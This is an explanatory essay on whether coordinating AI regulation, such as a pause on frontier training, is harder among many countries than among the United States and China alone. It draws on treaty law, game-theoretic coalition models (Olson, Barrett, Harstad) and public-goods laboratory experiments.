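# Is It Much Harder to Coordinate AI Regulation Across the World Than Among Two or Three Countries?

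## The claim and the objection

Countries coordinate AI regulation when their governments hold companies and agencies to common or compatible rules on building and using AI. Proposals range from testing models for safety before release to completely halting the training of more powerful models. Governments have reason to coordinate because a model trained in one country can do damage in another, and because a government that restrains only its own companies may let a rival get ahead.

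People who doubt that AI can be regulated internationally often argue that it is hopeless because the 193 member states of the United Nations would have to agree. A common reply is that only a few countries can build the most capable systems, so an agreement between the United States and China, perhaps with one other country, would achieve most of what is needed, and the rest of the world would follow.

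### Alexander's worry and Grace's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a well-known short version of the pessimistic view in an August 2022 post on why people who fear AI do not simply try to slow it down. Most of the post concerned relations between safety researchers and AI companies. In the version on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), it opened by imagining oil companies and environmental activists as one friendly "fossil fuel community".

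International coordination was one item among several. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, restated it that December in a reply, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She took Alexander's point to be roughly that "coordinating anything with the whole world seems wildly tricky", for instance because some countries are large, scary and hard to talk to. This combines a complaint about how many countries there are with one about what a few of them are like. A deal between Washington and Beijing would avoid only the first.

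Alexander meant the post as a summary of where the discussion stood, not as a case against slowing AI. After readers had begun to cite him as an authority against a slowdown, he wrote "I'm not against it" in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* in March 2023.

Grace thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as an explicit, central agreement that includes every party in the world and survives only while everyone resists a constant temptation to cheat. She notes that people also behave alike without negotiating. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone would gain by it, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, though many people find them handsome, because it would look strange. She argues that regulation could spread in a similar way if governments in different places wrote similar local rules, which would coordinate the world without a central agreement. They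 might well do so, since every rational government should worry about losing power to automated systems whose goals it cannot check.

Sand is a poor model for a product that companies compete to build, and Grace offers the comparison only for the case where AI is so dangerous that building it is not worth the risk even for the builder. For less extreme cases, she works through some small payoff games. Her better example is human cloning and genetic modification. She says it would make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue it and, to her knowledge, never explicitly agreed not to. She also lists nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and much medical research as technologies that caution has slowed, though she admits that their economic value is her guess. The list is decent evidence that restraint is common, but weaker evidence that a government would hold back if it believed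 its main rival was about to gain a permanent lead.

AI offers a modest example of coordination without a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the American and Chinese governments had made little progress towards a bilateral agreement on the most advanced AI, while leading developers in both countries had quietly converged on the need for safeguards. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed a set of safety commitments the month before. These commitments are voluntary, so a company can abandon them more easily than a state can withdraw from a treaty.

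*An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, April 2026) names four executives who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk but build it anyway: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Grace asks whether these four, if they decided together that they wanted a mutual pause, would really fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out verification and policing. One of those people is the leader of China, and Grace asks what exactly the problem would be in his case, whether none of the four has his phone number or they have nothing he wants.

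Her post shrinks the problem from nearly 200 governments to about five people, but events within months suggested that coordinating even so few can be hard. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that Altman and Musk had said much the same. The article also listed the remaining obstacles, which were competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Donald Trump. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The US and Chinese governments did not look ready to act in the companies' place either. According to Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, experts expected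 no such deal when the two presidents met the following week.

### A joint pause or a lone one

Much of the public argument against pausing AI is about a unilateral pause, which few people propose. Alexander satirised this in March 2026 in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China that would bind both countries and that both could check. The opponent keeps answering that America cannot pause unilaterally.

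The opponent in Alexander's dialogue is a caricature, but the supporter quotes real advocates when arguing that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause." Pause AI, which the dialogue describes as the biggest activist group in the area, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent, wants major powers to declare that they are willing to stop, with enough of them doing so that no country falls behind by stopping. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, before the pause becomes international.

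Three quotations can't show that this is true of everyone, but other proposals fit the pattern. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a deal among all major world powers, with a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the same two countries.

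The advocates differ on how many countries are needed. Yudkowsky asks for "enough" major powers, whereas Krueger would begin with two countries and widen the pause afterwards. An agreement among the few countries that matter most to a problem is called a *minilateral agreement*. Krueger treats one as a step towards a larger agreement, while people replying to the pessimists often treat it as most of the solution.

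### What "harder" can mean

The supporter in Alexander's dialogue keeps trying to find out whether the opponent worries that China would refuse to agree or that it would agree and then cheat. These are different problems, and it helps to separate three such failures because adding countries need not make each one worse to the same degree.

Agreeing on a text is harder with more governments because there are more interests to reconcile, and where negotiators work by consensus, a single government can block the result. But having only a few parties doesn't guarantee agreement. The historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be harder than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

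**Getting countries to join.** *Participation* means whether a country joins an agreement. A country that stays out may be *free riding*, benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself. It may also attract the activity that members have restricted, which is called *leakage*. For example, if two countries stopped training large models, their researchers might move to a third. How much an absence matters depends on which country is absent. A country is *pivotal* if the others would no longer find the agreement worth keeping without it. In a *weakest-link problem*, the outcome depends on the country that does least, so even a small country that stays out can undo the others' work.

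**Compliance** is whether a member country does what it promised. There is no world government to compel it, so a lasting agreement generally has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that every member prefers to keep it, perhaps because the others would stop restraining themselves if it broke the agreement. The number of members may matter less for compliance than what they can hide. Two rivals with hundreds of large data centres between them could be harder to check than fifty countries with none. The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue thinks that mutual monitoring of data centres could be less intrusive than past nuclear monitoring, but offers no details.

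All three depend on the agreement's *depth*, which is how much it makes countries change what they would otherwise have done. Diplomats can get nearly every country to sign a text that requires almost nothing, so a long list of members doesn't by itself show that broad coordination is easy, nor does a short list show that an agreement is deep.

### How a treaty comes about

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. States first negotiate a treaty, then adopt its text. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, adopting a treaty at an international conference requires the votes of only two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

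The next step is signature. Most treaties among many states are signed subject to *ratification*, the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. Until it ratifies, a state that has signed does not have to carry out the treaty, but it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. This gives its government time to seek approval at home and pass any laws it needs. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) notes that there is generally no time limit for ratifying.

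Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the treaty takes effect only when it *enters into force*, usually once a fixed number of states have consented. Some treaties also require the consent of particular kinds of state. Such a requirement, called a *minimum participation clause*, can protect early members from bearing the treaty's burdens alone. For example, an AI treaty could take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it. States that did not sign in time can often join later by *accession*, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

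The process can be slow even for uncontroversial matters. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, dates from 1969 but entered into force only in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, for treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999. Two states can move faster by exchanging instruments of ratification directly or agreeing that signature alone will bind them. Governments can also avoid binding obligations by issuing a declaration, a title they often choose for that reason.

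A treaty can start with a handful of members and binds only the states that consent to it, so the claim that nearly 200 governments would have to agree is legally wrong. But the same rule means that an AI treaty ratified by 190 countries would not bind a country that declined, even if that country trained the most powerful models in the world.

### Which rule, and whom it binds

How many countries have to consent depends on what they are consenting to. One possibility is a halt to training *frontier models*, the models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Training one takes a great deal of *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Early in 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the United States and one in China could make frontier or near-frontier models. By his count, a halt would have bound four to six companies in two countries.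 Ordinary users could have carried on as before. The pause in Alexander's dialogue leaves existing models running, and the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted preserves access to current applications.

For rules on the use of AI, though, the pessimist's large number of countries is much closer to the truth. A rule on how employers screen applicants or how police forces identify suspects has to reach employers and police forces, which every country has. A government with no AI company of its own would still need to write the law, train inspectors and pay for enforcement.

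Amodei's ranking of possible deals with China suggests that the rules that bind few actors are not necessarily the easiest to agree on. According to ABC News' summary of his September essay, the most feasible deal is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be more difficult, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. Yet a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons has to hold wherever someone might attempt to make them, while the speed limit would apply only to the few most advanced developers. He ranks the speed limit as the least feasible even though he argues that slowing down somewhat would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

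The number of countries that need to coordinate may not stay at two or three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". He does not say there how many countries these actors are in, and a country with several AI companies would still sign a treaty only once.

### Two premises

The case for starting with two or three countries rests on two premises. The first is that so few countries can build dangerous systems, and this will remain true for long enough, that the absence of other countries does little harm. This premise fails if capable developers spread quickly, or if work that the participating countries forbid can easily move abroad.

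The other premise is that the remaining countries will follow the leaders. They might copy the leaders' rules because they share the same fears, as Grace expects, or because their companies want to sell in the leaders' markets. The leaders could also pressure them by denying advanced chips to countries that stay outside. They would do this through *export controls*, national rules that ban the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a license for it. The premise fails if outsiders can get the chips elsewhere or earn more by hosting what the members have banned.

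How much each premise matters depends on the rule. For a halt to frontier training, the first premise could be nearly enough on its own, at least for a time. For rules on how people use AI, an agreement between the United States and China would not cover most of the world's users, so its success would depend almost entirely on whether other governments adopted the rules too.

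## Theory: when the number of countries matters

A *public good* benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. Clean air is the usual example, and protection from dangerous AI systems would be another. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups provide too little of such goods. Each member bears the full burden of its contribution but gets only part of the benefit, so self-interested members free ride unless someone forces them to contribute or rewards them for it. A small group may do better, because one member may value the good enough to provide some of it alone. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, writes that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

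The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) objected that a larger group also has more resources and more people who might contribute. This seems right for treaties. When more countries are involved, any one government can more easily avoid notice, but it is also more likely that a few governments will care enough to act. If those few can do the job themselves, what the others do matters little.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, gives three reasons why governments find it harder to cooperate as their number grows. The simplest is that they have more to work out. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments had to find a way to avoid war, whereas in 1914 several had to work out who mattered, what each wanted and what would satisfy them all. The number of pairs rises from one among two countries to 18,528 among 193, although countries that negotiate a common text don't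 have to negotiate most of those relationships separately.

A larger group is also more likely to include a bad partner, such as a government that cares little about the future or is too weak at home to notice cheating and respond to it. Punishment is harder to target as well. If one of two countries cheats, the other can cheat back, which hurts the cheater. But if one of twenty cheats and another retaliates by abandoning the agreement, the eighteen that complied suffer too, and some of them may abandon it in turn.

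The number of countries doesn't explain every failure, though. Oye points out that even with only two countries involved, the United States and the Soviet Union were bound to clash if both preferred an arms race to arms control. He calls this situation *Deadlock* and advises people trying to explain a conflict to suspect it before looking for subtler causes. An AI deal between only the United States and China could fail for the same reason.

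### Barrett's limit

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, put Olson's claim into mathematics and found that the largest workable group depends on the problem. He imagines N identical countries that choose again and again between cooperating, for instance by giving up a polluting activity, and carrying on as before. If z countries cooperate:

- A country that carries on gets bz, where b is what each cooperating country is worth to it.
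- A country that cooperates gets dz − c, where c is what cooperating costs it and d is what each cooperating country, itself included, is worth to it.

Barrett assumes that c is larger than d, so a country that cooperates alone loses, and that d is at least as large as b. He also restricts the values so that each country does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, even though every country would be better off if all cooperated than if all refused.

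The countries themselves have to punish cheating. They could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single violation. If they care enough about the future, this threat works for any number of countries, so coordinating 190 would be no harder than coordinating two. But Barrett doubts anyone would believe the threat, because governments can meet again after a violation, and they would all gain by forgiving it and starting afresh. He therefore requires an agreement to be *renegotiation-proof*, which means the countries responsible for a punishment must not all prefer to skip it.

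The punishment he settles on makes the cheater cooperate alone for one round while all the others carry on. Each of the others then gets b, because exactly one country is cooperating. If they forgave the cheater and everyone cooperated at once, each would get dN − c. They will go through with the punishment only if b is at least dN − c, and rearranging this gives Barrett's limit:

N ≤ (b + c)/d

He proves that, under his assumptions, no other punishment could hold a larger group together. He then works out three cases.

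| b | d | c | (b + c)/d | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 150 |

The payoffs in the middle row fit Barrett's definition of the problem only when there are six or seven countries, so full cooperation is unachievable there.

The 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but they gain little from it. Each gives up 149 and gets back 150, a net gain of 1. If 150 countries had the payoffs in the top row and all cooperated, each would gain 446. However, punishing a cheater requires the others to give up their gains for a round. They would be much less willing to give up 446 than 1, so a cheater in the more valuable agreement can expect the others to forgive it. Barrett concludes that the whole world can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

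"Little to gain" refers to what the agreement adds, which may be small even when the restraint is very valuable. Barrett thinks every industrial country would have wanted to ban ozone-destroying chemicals even if no other country did, so the treaty had the easier job of bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving abroad.

Barrett also considers what would happen if every country could be trusted to keep its promises and only had to choose whether to sign. With the payoffs in the top row and five countries in the world, two sign and get 2 each, while three stay out and get 6 each. When b equals d, guaranteed compliance does not enlarge the group. The worst a member can do by cheating is what it could do legally by leaving, so an agreement that can stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating. Barrett therefore sees participation, rather than compliance, as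 the main obstacle.

### Would the others really forgive a cheater?

Barrett's limit depends on his renegotiation assumption. Without it, patient countries can sustain cooperation in groups of any size. *Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation* (2016) drops the assumption and requires only that each country, acting alone, would want to carry out its part of the punishment. Its simulations include a self-enforcing treaty that achieves efficient climate policy.

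Governments may be less forgiving than Barrett supposes. They might punish out of anger, or to protect their reputation in other disputes. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) build a model in which the leading country can't simply overlook a violation, but they don't rule out every renegotiation. They are "not sure" that full renegotiation-proofness is plausible, because they don't believe institutions can adjust to survive every change in their environment.

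A different criticism is that Barrett gives his countries only one clumsy weapon. Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, list the restrictions in his model. For example, each country must do either everything or nothing, everyone sees violations immediately and at no cost, and the only sanction is to stop one's own efforts. (They also tested two of its predictions on students and found very little support for them.)

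When countries can adjust how much they do, they can punish a cheater without hurting themselves. In *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011) propose that a country that cuts its emissions too little should owe larger cuts in the next period, while the others owe less and the total stays the same. The others benefit from this punishment, so they have no reason to waive it. Heitzig and his colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no country or group of countries can gain by deviating from the scheme or persuade the rest to renegotiate it.

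This seems to be the most damaging criticism, at least for agreements about quantities. A treaty that capped each country's training compute could lower a cheater's cap and raise everyone else's. A complete ban has no caps to adjust, so Barrett's worry is more serious in that case.

### Three members, and why real treaties have more

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes a well-known result in which the limit is three countries. Its letters have different meanings from Barrett's. Each country chooses a contribution x, which counts only what it does beyond what it would have done anyway. Contributing x costs a country bx²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last, and the country gains c from every unit that another country contributes.

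Suppose m countries form a group and choose the contribution that is best for the group as a whole. When a member contributes x, one more unit from it gives c to each of the other m − 1 members and lowers its own payoff by bx, so each member contributes x = (m − 1)c/b. In units of c²/b, each member gives up (m − 1)²/2 and receives (m − 1)² from the others, for a net gain of (m − 1)²/2. If one member leaves, the remaining m − 1 each cut their contribution to (m − 2)c/b, and the country that left receives (m − 1)(m − 2) in the same units while contributing nothing.

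| Members in the group | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 |

In a group of four, a member gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving, so somebody leaves. In a group of three, a member gets 2 either way, so it has no reason to leave. Larger groups are even less stable because the members ask so much of one another that the saving from leaving grows faster than the loss. The values of b and c don't change this result because they scale both payoffs equally.

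Real treaties often have far more than three members, a mismatch economists call the "Paradox of International Agreements". Part of the explanation is that the number three comes from the model's particular cost and benefit curves. Harstad also reviews several factors that the simple model leaves out.

One is foresight. In the table, a deserter assumes that everyone else will stay. Suppose instead that countries can leave but can't come back, and that each thinks ahead. If one country leaves a group of five, a second will leave the remaining four, and the group will shrink to three. The first deserter would end up with 6, less than the 8 it had, so it stays. Groups of five and eight hold together this way, but groups of four and six do not.

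Staying out of a climate agreement is less attractive if the other countries would then sign only a short one, which they may do in the hope that the absent country will soon return. Short agreements discourage investment in green technology, because a country that has invested can cut emissions more cheaply, so it can expect negotiators to ask it for larger cuts in the next agreement. Lower investment leads to higher emissions, which harm the absent country too. Members can also pay reluctant countries to join or impose trade sanctions on those that refuse.

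In Harstad's account, group size affects compliance differently from participation. Suppose a single violation ends cooperation for good. If members contribute what is best for the group, each will keep its promise as long as it values next period's payoff at least half as much as this period's. This threshold is the same for three members or a hundred. For a fixed contribution, compliance becomes easier as the group grows, because a cheater loses the cooperation of more partners.

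This result relies on the unforgiving threat that Barrett rejects, and on the other countries noticing when one cheats. Harstad shows that if they catch a cheater only some of the time, members may have to promise less. Unlike Barrett, he thinks getting countries to comply is arguably harder than getting them to join. When a country stays out, the others see it and contribute less from the start, whereas a cheater benefits from their full contributions until they find out. Harstad's view is more convincing for secret AI training, since Barrett assumes that all actions are public.

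### When countries are unequal

Barrett and Harstad both derive their limits for identical countries. In frontier AI, countries are far from identical, so the example below uses unequal countries. Its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a dangerous activity totals 100 points worldwide, with 75 in country A, 15 in country B and 1 in each of ten small countries. A country that stops loses 1 for each of its own points, and every country gains 0.9 for each point stopped anywhere. No country would stop alone, because it would lose 1 per point and gain only 0.9.

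| Who stops | Gain to A | Gain to B | Gain to each small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | −7.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| A and B | 6 | 66 | 81 |
| Everyone | 15 | 75 | 89 |

A pact between A and B stops 90 points and gives each country a benefit of 81. A pays 75 and nets 6, while B pays 15 and nets 66. If B quit, A would lose 7.5 by continuing alone, so it would quit too, and B would end up with nothing. If A quit, B would be paying 15 for a benefit of 13.5, so it would also quit. Both countries are therefore pivotal. Each can credibly threaten to leave if the other does, because leaving would then be in its own interest. Barrett's renegotiation problem doesn't arise, and the pact is self-enforcing.

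A small country, by contrast, loses 0.1 by joining, because it gives up 1 and gets back 0.9. All ten small countries would be better off if they all joined (89 each instead of 81), but each does slightly better by staying out while the others join. A and B can't do much about this by threatening to end their pact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup that carried out such a threat would only harm itself. The pact is worth 6 to A and 66 to B, and a small country that stays out deprives each of them of 0.9, so neither would end the pact over that.

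A and B could pay a small country to join. Each small country that stops gives A and B a combined benefit of 1.8 and needs only a little more than 0.1 to make up for its loss.

So far the example supports the people who say that two countries would be enough. But it does so only within a certain range. Let v stand for what each stopped point is worth to every country, which was 0.9 above:

- If v is above 1, every country would stop on its own and no treaty is necessary.
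- If v is between about 0.83 and 1, A and B can sustain a pact by themselves.
- If v is 0.8, A loses 3 in a pact with B alone. It gains only if at least four small countries join as well, and if exactly four do, each of the four is pivotal despite having just 1% of the activity.
- If v is below 0.75, A loses even if the whole world stops.

Leakage, in which some of the activity that A and B stop moves to the small countries, narrows the range further. At v = 0.9, A's benefit without leakage was 81 and its cost is 75. If leakage removes more than 6 of the 81, or about 7.4%, A no longer gains and leaves the pact, and B follows. That is less than 7 of A and B's 90 points, spread over ten countries that began with 10 between them. The small countries can therefore make the pact fail by taking in the activity it forbids, even though they were too small to matter when they only stayed out.

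B would tolerate far more leakage than A because it gives up only 15. The pact is most fragile in A, which has the most work to stop, so A's government would have good reason to ask about countries outside the pact before signing. The payoff table can't settle how much frontier work could move, which is an empirical question.

### Races and weak links

All of these models assume that a country gains by carrying on while others hold back, which Grace disputes for AI. Her essay describes games in which two players each decide whether to build something. In the *arms race*, building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes the other's possessions, worth 10. In the *suicide race*, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, and each builder also pays the cost of 1. The *safety-or-suicide race* is halfway between them, with a 50% chance that building ends in disaster. The payoffs to one player are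 as follows.

| | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player is always better off building, which is the dilemma that Olson and Barrett worry about. In the suicide race, which Grace compares to eating sand, a player is better off not building even if the other player builds. The number of countries then hardly matters as long as every government understands the danger, though more countries make it more likely that one of them will misunderstand it.

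In the safety-or-suicide race, each player wants to do what the other does. With Grace's payoffs, the game takes this form when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% it becomes an arms race again, and above 90% it becomes a suicide race. Grace says she made up the payoffs, so the real thresholds could be anywhere. But the model shows that two governments with the same interests could behave in opposite ways because they disagree about the risk. Evidence about the danger might therefore help an agreement more than involving fewer countries would.

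The middle game resembles the *Stag Hunt*, which Oye describes. Hunters surround a stag, and if all of them stay at their posts, all eat well. But if one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the rest go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, but each hunter will wait for it only if sure that all the others will too. This is a weakest-link problem, so adding players does make cooperation harder.

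With Grace's payoffs for the safety-or-suicide race, a player should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that the other will. This can be extended to many countries by assuming that one builder is enough to do all the damage and that each country has an independent 99% chance of holding back. A country can then be 99% sure that one other country will hold back, just over 80% sure that 22 others will all hold back, and about 15% sure that 192 will. But only countries able to build matter, and if there were only five others, confidence would still be 95%.

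Whether a smaller group can help also depends on what it is trying to do. Oye contrasts trade deals with embargoes. Two countries can open their markets to each other while keeping them closed to everyone else, so they don't need other countries to take part. But when several countries try to deny a rival some critical technology, a single supplier that doesn't comply can provide it. A two-country halt to frontier training would be more like the trade deal until a third country could do the training, and then it would be more like the embargo.

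### Depth against breadth

Harstad changes one assumption in his three-member model to show how asking less of countries can attract more of them. Each member now gives every other member's interests only a fraction w of the weight it gives its own, rather than doing what is best for the whole group. The group can then have up to 1 + 2/w members, which is three, as before, when w = 1 and 21 when w = 0.1. A w of just over 0.01 is low enough for the group to include all 193 members of the United Nations.

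Under this formula, each member of an agreement of the largest possible size contributes 2c/b, whatever the value of w. Each country in the group of three contributes the same amount, so 193 countries with modest promises do about 64 times as much in total. Their agreement is shallow only compared with what so many countries could achieve.

This is a good argument for breadth when countries are alike and each can choose how much to do, as with emissions. It applies poorly when there are a few large countries and many small ones. In the illustrative example above, a pact between A and B stops 90 of the 100 points, so bringing in everyone else adds 10 at most. Weakening A and B's obligations to attract the others would be a bad trade, unless the others were a serious source of leakage.

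In Stone and colleagues' model of unequal countries, a leading state decides how much effort to demand, and every member has to make the same effort. A small state's effort produces little, so the state may not benefit enough from its own contribution to justify making it. The more the leader demands, the more small states drop out. If a member cheats, the leader is supposed to suspend the whole arrangement for a while, but it will do so only if that member is important enough to justify the loss. A and B had the same problem with the small countries.

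In simulations of thousands of worlds with randomly drawn countries, a larger leader demanded more and kept fewer partners. As the leader grew from about a third of the other countries' combined size to half of it, its demand rose by 59% in worlds with many small states, and its partners' share of the others' combined size fell from 44% to 32%. In worlds with fewer and more equal states, demand rose by 47% and the share fell only from 62% to 54%. If this is right, a dominant AI power would be inclined towards a narrow, demanding pact, and more countries would cooperate as its lead shrank.

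Stone and his colleagues find a trade-off between depth and breadth only in some cases. In one of their worked examples, the leader has a size of 0.86 and the smallest other state 0.02, and the leader must ask for less each time the coalition broadens. In another, where the smallest state has a size of 0.12, the leader can ask for more at each step. Tiny members cause the trade-off because they stay in the coalition only if the leader asks for little.

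The trade-off also depends on the rule that every country makes the same effort. Stone and his colleagues acknowledge that a leader who could set a separate quota for each country would get universal participation. They set this case aside because they want to explain why participation varies, and because most international agreements use general formulas. Separate quotas may be quite practical for AI. A treaty could require the United States and China to halt frontier training, and require countries with no frontier developers only to refuse to host it, which would be a small burden for most governments.

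Members can also keep the benefits to themselves. In the model, when members can easily exclude outsiders, every state contributes and the free-rider problem disappears. Nobody can exclude a country from the safety that a halt in training brings, but members could deny outsiders advanced chips or access to the best models. Oye notes that arrangements that shut others out harm them, which may drive them either to join or to undermine the agreement.

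### Large groups that agree easily, and small groups that lead them

Sometimes countries don't want to cheat and only need to settle on the same option. For example, any of several formats for reporting AI accidents might work, as long as everyone uses the same one. *Coordination in large numbers* (Earnest 2008) simulated states that had to choose among three possible agreements while domestic politics limited what they could accept. Large groups reached a common solution more easily than small ones, because they formed denser networks through which states learned one another's preferences. So the large number of countries that worries pessimists could be harmless, or even useful, for technical standards that nobody gains by breaking. This is consistent with Olson, whose argument concerns members who would rather let others contribute.

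When agreement is harder to reach, a small group of countries within a larger body often leads the negotiations. Kahler (1992) notes in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* that the trade and financial institutions founded after 1945 kept entry easy enough for weaker and poorer states to join. But Stone and his colleagues read him as arguing that multilateralism generally works only in small groups of countries that cooperate intensively. On this account, two or three governments can negotiate the main agreement and let others join, so a country can be a member without having had much part in the negotiation.

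Such a group has to be very small to lead. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each created a steering committee, but Bailin's *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* quotes a judgment that both committees were still too large and too varied to lead.

It also matters whether a small group works inside or outside established institutions. In nuclear diplomacy, the United States has set up small forums outside them, according to the University of Stirling's *Minilateralism, effective multilateralism and the global nuclear order*. These forums invariably met resistance when they tried to bring their work back into the institutions, because other states saw them as secretive and illegitimate. Small groups inside the institutions can publish working papers and hold open events, which gives everyone else a chance to respond. A pact negotiated by the United States and China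 alone would start outside. That might not matter for a halt that bound only those two countries, but it could make other governments less willing to adopt their rules or to refuse to host the work they had banned.

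## Laboratory experiments on group size

The models in the previous section assume that every country does whatever benefits it most. Economists have tested how people actually behave by having students play these games for money. An experimenter can change the size of the group while keeping the rest of the game the same, which nobody can do with a treaty.

### Paying into a common fund

Olson's argument implies that hardly anyone in a very large group will contribute, because each contribution makes so little difference. Most experiments have used groups of four to six people, too small to test this. In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) connected four German laboratories over the internet because one laboratory didn't have enough seats. A live video link let the students see that the other players were real.

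Each student received €1.20 in each of ten rounds and chose how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund. For every euro in the fund, each member of the group received a fixed return, whether or not they had contributed. The return was 25 cents in groups of 8, and 2 or 4 cents in groups of 60 or 100. A selfish player should contribute nothing, because a euro kept is worth more to that player than a euro contributed, yet everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody does.

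In all, 2,840 students took part. The table gives average contributions as a share of the money each student received. It leaves out 32 other groups of eight that played inside a single laboratory and behaved much like the connected ones.

| Group size | Return to each member per euro | Return to the whole group per euro | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | €0.25 | €2.00 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
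| 60 | €0.02 | €1.20 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | €0.04 | €2.40 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | €0.02 | €2.00 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | €0.04 | €4.00 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

The groups of 100 with the 4-cent return contributed nearly as much as the groups of eight, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only eight groups of each size, the test could have missed a real difference that large. Still, contributions were far above the near-zero level that Weimann and colleagues took Olson to predict. They conclude that large groups can provide a public good in the same way as small ones. Matching the small groups is a fairly low standard, however, since contributions in the groups of eight had fallen by more than two thirds by the last round.

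The result also depends on which groups one compares. Contributions in groups of 100 nearly matched those in groups of eight when a euro in the fund was worth €4 in total to the larger group and €2 to the smaller one. When a euro was worth €2 to both, contributions in the groups of 100 were only half as high as in the groups of eight. So people cooperate less when the same total benefit is shared among more people.

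Protecting one country from dangerous AI doesn't use up the protection of another, so the fairer comparison for AI keeps each member's return fixed as the group grows. In that comparison, larger groups contributed a larger share. With a 4-cent return, contributions averaged 10.3% in groups of 30, 15.5% in groups of 40, 20.2% in groups of 60 and 22.8% in groups of 100. Some of these figures come from a second series of experiments, which brought the total number of students to 5,160.

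Weimann and his colleagues think people contribute more when they can easily see that cooperation benefits everyone. They measure how easy this is to see by taking each member's return and subtracting the return at which the group would only break even, which is one divided by the number of members. The difference is 0.01 both for groups of 20 with a 6-cent return and for groups of 100 with a 2-cent return. The two group sizes contributed similar shares, 12.0% and 13.4% respectively.

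Earlier studies of large groups mostly used much higher returns. According to Weimann and colleagues, Diederich and colleagues (2016) ran an online experiment with groups of 10, 40 and 100 and a return of 30 cents per euro, and larger groups contributed slightly more. But Isaac and colleagues (1994) ran seven groups of 40 with a return of only 3 cents. Six of these played over several days for extra course credit, and their contributions started above zero and then declined, as in small groups. The seventh played in one sitting for cash. Its contributions fell to about 5% by the fifth round and to nothing by the tenth, as Olson would have expected, but this was only one group.

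These experiments do not test Barrett's limit on group size, which concerns full cooperation backed by punishment. Weimann's students saw only the average contribution, so they could not tell who was free riding. The experiments also leave out much of what helps small groups in real life, where members usually know one another, talk face to face and care what the others think. Weimann and his colleagues acknowledge that anonymous games describe large groups better than small ones. Two governments negotiating over AI would therefore have advantages that the groups of eight lacked.

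### When the lowest effort decides

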